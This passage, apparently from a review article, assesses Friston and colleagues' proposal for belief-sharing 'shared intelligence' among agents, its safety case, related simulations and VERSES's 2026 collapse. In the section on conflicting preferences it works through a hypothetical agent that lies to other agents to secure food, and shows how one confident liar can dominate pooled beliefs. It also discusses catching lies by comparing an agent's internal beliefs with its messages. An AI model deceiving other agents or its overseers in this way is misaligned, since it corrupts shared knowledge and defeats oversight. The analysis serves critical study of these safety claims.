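A group may do poorly even when each agent counts its evidence correctly. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that when animals share information only indirectly, for example by reacting to each other's movements, each animal may reach a minimum of its own free energy without the group reaching a minimum of its own. They call it an open question how individuals should change their models to lower the group's free energy.

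They cite *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (Heins, Klein and colleagues, 2023), which presents a special case where individual and collective inference do match. A spin glass is a physicist's model of many two-state units that influence one another. The researchers designed agents whose joint behaviour was equivalent to sampling from such a system, so the group could be said to perform inference of its own. But the researchers call the equivalence "very fragile", since simple changes to the agents' models or interactions broke it.

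In *As One and Many* (2025), Waade, Olesen and colleagues, including Friston, had groups of 4 to 100 simulated agents vote on which of three slot machines to play. They then fitted a model to the group's choices as if it were a single player, to estimate how consistently it picked the option it thought best. When the agents were identical and the group chose each machine in proportion to the votes it received, the group was exactly as consistent as its members. It was much more consistent than they were under majority rule, and much less consistent when they wanted different outcomes. Someone who saw only the group's choices might therefore mistake its members' conflicting preferences for confusion.

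*A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (2026) proves, more generally, that minimising collective free energy leads to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by changing its behaviour alone. But all the agents might still do better if they changed together, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

A group can also appear to make inferences that its members don't make. In *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, Heins (2026) simulated schools of golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water. Each fish only adjusts its speed to the light and responds to its neighbours, and none can tell which way the water gets darker. But differences in speed across the school contain that information, and Heins proposes that the school's movement amounts to a Bayesian estimate of the direction. He divides the school into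 overlapping patches and adds up their evidence, a process he describes as federated inference. In large schools, the estimates for individual patches were already overconfident. With 128 fish, their squared error was about three times what their uncertainty implied, even though Heins had allowed for correlations between neighbouring fish's readings.

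## Would belief sharing make AI safer, and how has the programme fared?

In the 2022 white paper, Friston and colleagues use slime moulds, the cells of a growing body, and schools of fish that sense more than any one fish as patterns for artificial intelligence. They describe a network of people, software, robots and sensors, each with its own view of the world, rather than the single, very capable machine people often picture. They call this shared intelligence.

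They illustrate it with six people in a dark room who are touching an elephant and call out what they feel. Like the birds, they would recognise the elephant sooner together than one of them could alone, as long as they shared words for its parts, such as "trunk".

In a large network, each message would have to contain the sender's belief, what the belief is about and where it came from. The white paper therefore calls for a common protocol with spatial addresses, which a working group at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers was already developing. IEEE approved the resulting standard, IEEE 2874-2025, on 28 May 2025 and lists it as active (IEEE, 2025). Gabriel René, a founder of VERSES, chaired the group, and the standard's text is identical to a document that the Spatial Web Foundation supplied. VERSES's *Spatial Web Standards Approval* names the standard's two parts, a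 modelling language called HSML and a transaction protocol called HSTP. IEEE's summary covers finding devices, describing objects, checking credentials and automating contracts, but not a format for exchanging probabilities, and approval doesn't show that anyone uses the standard.

The white paper sets out four stages beyond conventional AI such as deep learning, which it labels S0. These are the stages as they stand in the revised version of January 2024:

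| Stage | What the agents do | Proof of principle | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, sentient | Update beliefs, and act to gain information and preferred outcomes | Established | 6 months |
| S2, sophisticated | Plan by asking what they would believe after an action | Established | 1 year |
| S3, sympathetic | Take the perspective of users and other agents | Provisional | 2 years |
| S4, shared | Form a collective with people and other agents | Aspirational | 8 years |

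"Sentient" here means only that an agent responds to what it senses. The authors equate S2 with what people usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve problems in any domain at human level or above. They roughly equate S4 with superintelligence.

### The argument for safety

The safety argument begins with transparency. An agent with an explicit generative model represents its beliefs as probabilities over distinct states of the world. After an accident, an investigator could look up what the agent believed and how it reached that belief, and search for bias in the same way. Friston and colleagues contrast such agents with current AI systems, which they call largely "black boxes".

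They also treat alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to share human values, as part of a broader capacity for sympathy. Agents that share parts of a model can take each other's perspective and understand the world similarly enough to act together.

The rest of the argument is that a network that pools different views needs members who know different things, whereas most ants in a colony are interchangeable. Every person has had experiences that nobody else has had, so the authors conclude that developers "not only ought to, but for architectural reasons must" protect people's individuality.

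They don't claim that this makes the network safe by itself. Its members might align so closely that healthy differences disappear, or they might settle into relations like those between predator and prey. Adding layers for the network to monitor itself would raise the question of who has authority over those layers. Biased data would still produce biased systems, and the authors think regulation, social policy and ethical norms will probably be necessary too.

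Transparency is the most convincing part of the argument, at least for something like the three birds, whose 108 combinations of states a person could read through. It is harder when agents learn their own models, because nobody has labelled the states they come up with. Friston and colleagues suggest that invented codes could protect agents' privacy, but these codes would also shut out a safety investigator. An investigator with access to an agent's internal beliefs could at least compare them with its messages and catch it lying. Other agents couldn't, because they receive only the messages.

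The argument about individuals gives more reason to protect information than to protect people. When two birds look behind the same hedge, the second adds nothing to what the pair learns, so the network could do without it. Likewise, a person would get no protection if someone else had the same knowledge. Someone with unusual knowledge would be valuable to the network, but it might watch them more closely rather than treat them better.

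### Agreeing on the facts while wanting different things

Agents need more than shared beliefs to coordinate. A hawk and a sparrow may both be 89% sure that the sparrow is at A and still want different outcomes. In active inference, an agent's beliefs about hidden states are separate from its preferences about outcomes, and the birds in the 2023 paper share only their beliefs.

Those birds also have no conflicts and cannot lie. Suppose instead that a bird wants food and chooses its calls by expected free energy, as in the design that Friston and colleagues set aside. It knows there is one worm, at A, and its preferences put 90% on eating and 10% on going hungry. If it calls "A", another bird will come and each will have an even chance of getting the worm. If it calls "B", the other bird will leave and it will certainly eat. Expected free energy is 0.51 for the honest call and 0.11 for the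 lie, so the softmax rule would make the bird lie 60% of the time, even though its inference is working perfectly.

Under the 2023 sharing rule, one confident liar can dominate a group just as one confidently mistaken bird can. If two honest birds report 4:1 for A and a third falsely reports 99:1 for B, the odds for A are again 16:99, or 14%. But a liar can report any odds it likes, and while four such honest birds can outvote a claim of 99:1, it would take ten to outvote 999,999:1. Likelihood sharing doesn't solve this, because a bird can lie about new evidence as easily as about its whole belief.

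Listeners could protect themselves by assuming that one call in ten is false. No single call could then shift the odds by more than a factor of nine, and the same three reports would leave A at about 50%. But this caution also weakens honest reports. Without the liar, the two honest birds would bring the group to 89% instead of 94%.

It would be better for agents to learn which senders to trust. The simulated birds can't do this because they have a channel for each topic rather than each caller. The white paper's messages would identify their origin, and the IEEE standard includes verifiable credentials. A credential can establish who sent a message but not whether it is true, and a sender could be accurate for years and then lie about something important.

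Friston and colleagues say that choosing what to listen to is "in principle" a solved problem, at least in simple cases, because an agent can pick the messages it expects to learn most from. An agent that trusted senders' stated confidence would then favour those who always sounded certain. The white paper notes in passing that agents with preferences about whom they interact with can form echo chambers.

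Friston recognises a similar problem among people. In hbarjournal's interview *Karl Friston — Functioning Brains and Psychotic Societies*, he argues that everyone online listens to everyone else without being able to tell what is true or relevant. He recommends fewer connections, organised in a hierarchy, and says that "dense connectivity is the killer". The white paper, by contrast, predicts that superintelligence will emerge from "dense interactions" between agents. The two views may be compatible, since the white paper also favours sparse connections, and a few connections can carry many interactions. But a hierarchy gives some members control over what others hear, which could lead to the abuse of power that the white paper warns about.

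### Can agents understand or share each other's goals?

One reply is to give agents a theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe and want. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier multi-agent work for mostly assuming that all agents have the same model. The criticism covers likelihood sharing, which four of the five authors had worked on themselves.

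Their agent keeps its own beliefs separate from what it thinks another agent believes. In one simulation, two agents start in opposite corners of a three-by-three grid and want to swap places. Two ordinary agents head for the centre, collide and remain stuck. When one of them has theory of mind, it predicts the other's route and goes around. In another simulation, both agents know about the same apple. The agent with theory of mind expects the other to take it and searches elsewhere, and both eat.

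The agents coordinate without exchanging messages, so a false message can't mislead them. But the agent with theory of mind still plans only for its own preferences. It avoids the collision because getting stuck would keep it from its goal, and it leaves the apple because it expects the other agent to get there first. Theory of mind would also help the bird with the worm to lie, because lying well requires knowing what the listener will believe.

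Pitliya and colleagues gave the agent the other agent's goals in advance and tested only tasks in which those goals were largely compatible. They leave direct conflict to future work. They also report that computation grows exponentially with the number of agents, which would be a serious obstacle to the planetary network in the white paper.

*Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues, 2024) deals directly with shared goals. "Protention" is the philosopher Edmund Husserl's term for the implicit anticipation of what is about to happen, such as the next note of a tune. Active inference represents preferences as expectations, so a group can share a goal by sharing expectations about the future. The researchers use category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how things combine, to describe agents that predict one another and to join their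 views into a consensus.

This gives a precise meaning to having a common goal, but it doesn't explain how agents with opposed goals would acquire one. Albarracin and colleagues expect alignment among agents that already have similar enough goals and surroundings. They give the example of a path that walkers have worn across a park, which makes others more likely to go the same way. The path is of little use to someone who wants to go somewhere else.

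Friston and colleagues offer a more promising reply, suggesting that a truly intelligent AI would be curious about what people are likely to choose and would ask them. De Vries makes a related point about standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward its designers specify. Because the reward is external to the agent's beliefs, the agent has no principled way to resolve doubts about whether the reward is the right one. An active-inference agent can instead represent preferences in its model and learn about them from experience.

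This could make an agent more open to correction, but somebody still has to choose its preferences. In *Toward Design of Synthetic Active Inference Agents by Mere Mortals*, De Vries (2023) imagines an engineer called Sarah, whose robot must enter a building and switch off a valve. His proposed software would handle the inference, but Sarah would have to specify the robot's preferences or constraints. An agent also needs a reason to use what it learns about people for their benefit, since fraudsters also try to learn what people want.

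### Criticism of the framework and of the theory behind it

Some of the criticism comes from psychiatry. *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference* points out that the work on federated inference doesn't address pathology. It models folie à deux, a condition in which two people share a delusion. Each person's beliefs depend on their senses, their prior expectations and their partner, and the danger comes when the partner's influence dominates both the senses and the prior expectations. Çatal and colleagues' agents had a similar problem when they trusted one another over their own failure to see an object.

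A separate dispute concerns the free energy principle, which holds that anything that maintains a boundary with its surroundings will behave as if it were minimising free energy. Bruineberg and colleagues' warning against treating a statistical boundary as a real one is part of this dispute. If they are right, drawing a Markov blanket around a network doesn't show that the network is a single mind, a question the white paper leaves open. The rule for combining the birds' beliefs is unaffected, because researchers can test it against ordinary probability theory. De Vries also notes that Beck and Ramstead reach the principle's core result without Friston's physical assumptions, by combining Markov blankets with a general rule for choosing probabilities when information is incomplete.

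The principle matters more to the white paper's larger forecast. Friston and colleagues apply it to everything that persists, even a rock, whose interior in some sense "knows" that its surroundings are below its melting point. Engineers can't use a description that fits rocks, by itself, to predict which networks will become intelligent or treat people well. The authors accept that essential features of complex intelligence may depend on details of evolutionary history that are hard to predict from first principles.

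### What happened to VERSES

The white paper has twenty authors, including the founders of VERSES, René and Dan Mapes. All twenty gave the company as an affiliation, and Friston was its chief scientist. The company therefore had a commercial interest in the ideas.

On 19 December 2023, two weeks after the federated inference paper went online, VERSES published an open letter to OpenAI's board. According to VERSES's *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough*, the letter ran as a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times*. In it, VERSES invited OpenAI to collaborate, citing OpenAI's charter promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with suitable values that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

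Wright (2023) reported in *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI* that the letter claimed "a significant internal breakthrough". VERSES (2023) said in its press release that its agents might soon match and surpass leading deep-learning systems with orders of magnitude less data. It promised validation tests in the coming months but gave no benchmark results.

Just over two years later, VERSES was in serious financial trouble. On 16 January 2026, it announced that it was cutting about half its staff to reduce costs and concentrate on its main market. Its market value was then about C$14 million. On 10 February, it announced that René and Mapes had resigned for personal reasons, and David Scott became interim chief executive.

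VERSES announced on 18 June 2026 that it would end its AI research and development. The board cited limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of the company's products and the time needed to earn revenue. Scott said the company had tried for four months to raise money, merge or sell assets, without completing a deal. VERSES also accepted Friston's resignation but gave no clear reason for it. Two other executives left after disagreements with the board over matters including unpaid wages.

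VERSES ran short of money, but that doesn't make the mathematics of belief sharing less valid. The state of the company's products is more relevant, although only to the engineering. It counts somewhat against the company's 2023 forecast that its agents would soon outperform deep learning.

### The roadmap in late 2026

If the timeframes run from the January 2024 revision, S3 was due in January 2026 and S4 is due in 2032. Pitliya and colleagues' agents plan by predicting what they would believe after an action, as S2 requires, and one of them takes another's perspective, as S3 requires. But they do this on a nine-square grid. The white paper defines its stages mainly by how an agent reasons, so an agent can meet the definition of S2 without anything like general intelligence.

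The leading agent systems in late 2026 run on language models, which belong to the white paper's starting stage, S0. De Vries, who supports active inference, acknowledges that these systems rival or exceed human experts at tasks like processing documents and writing code. The white paper questioned whether people and machines could communicate in ordinary language without modifying it. Language models have made this practical, though sentences don't usually carry the exact probabilities that belief sharing requires.

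De Vries sees more room for active inference in robots, which have to act in real time with limited power and incomplete information. He thinks a team of toddlers would probably beat the world-champion humanoid robots at football. As an alternative, he sketches a team of active-inference robots that signal to their neighbours and coordinate without a central controller, but he doesn't build or test it.

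De Vries's assessment of the engineering has changed little. In 2023, he wrote that the benefits of shared intelligence were "hard to overstate", but that the required technology was very demanding and not yet available. The number of plans an agent must consider grows exponentially, while a small device has little computing power. In March 2026, he called the theoretical case solid and the engineering case "largely unvalidated", because most of the claimed advantages had appeared only in small experiments. He also listed shortages of production-quality software and suitably trained engineers. He described changing a model's structure while a robot is working as an ongoing research problem in 2023, and in 2026 he still considered it an open question how agents could choose new structures through message passing.
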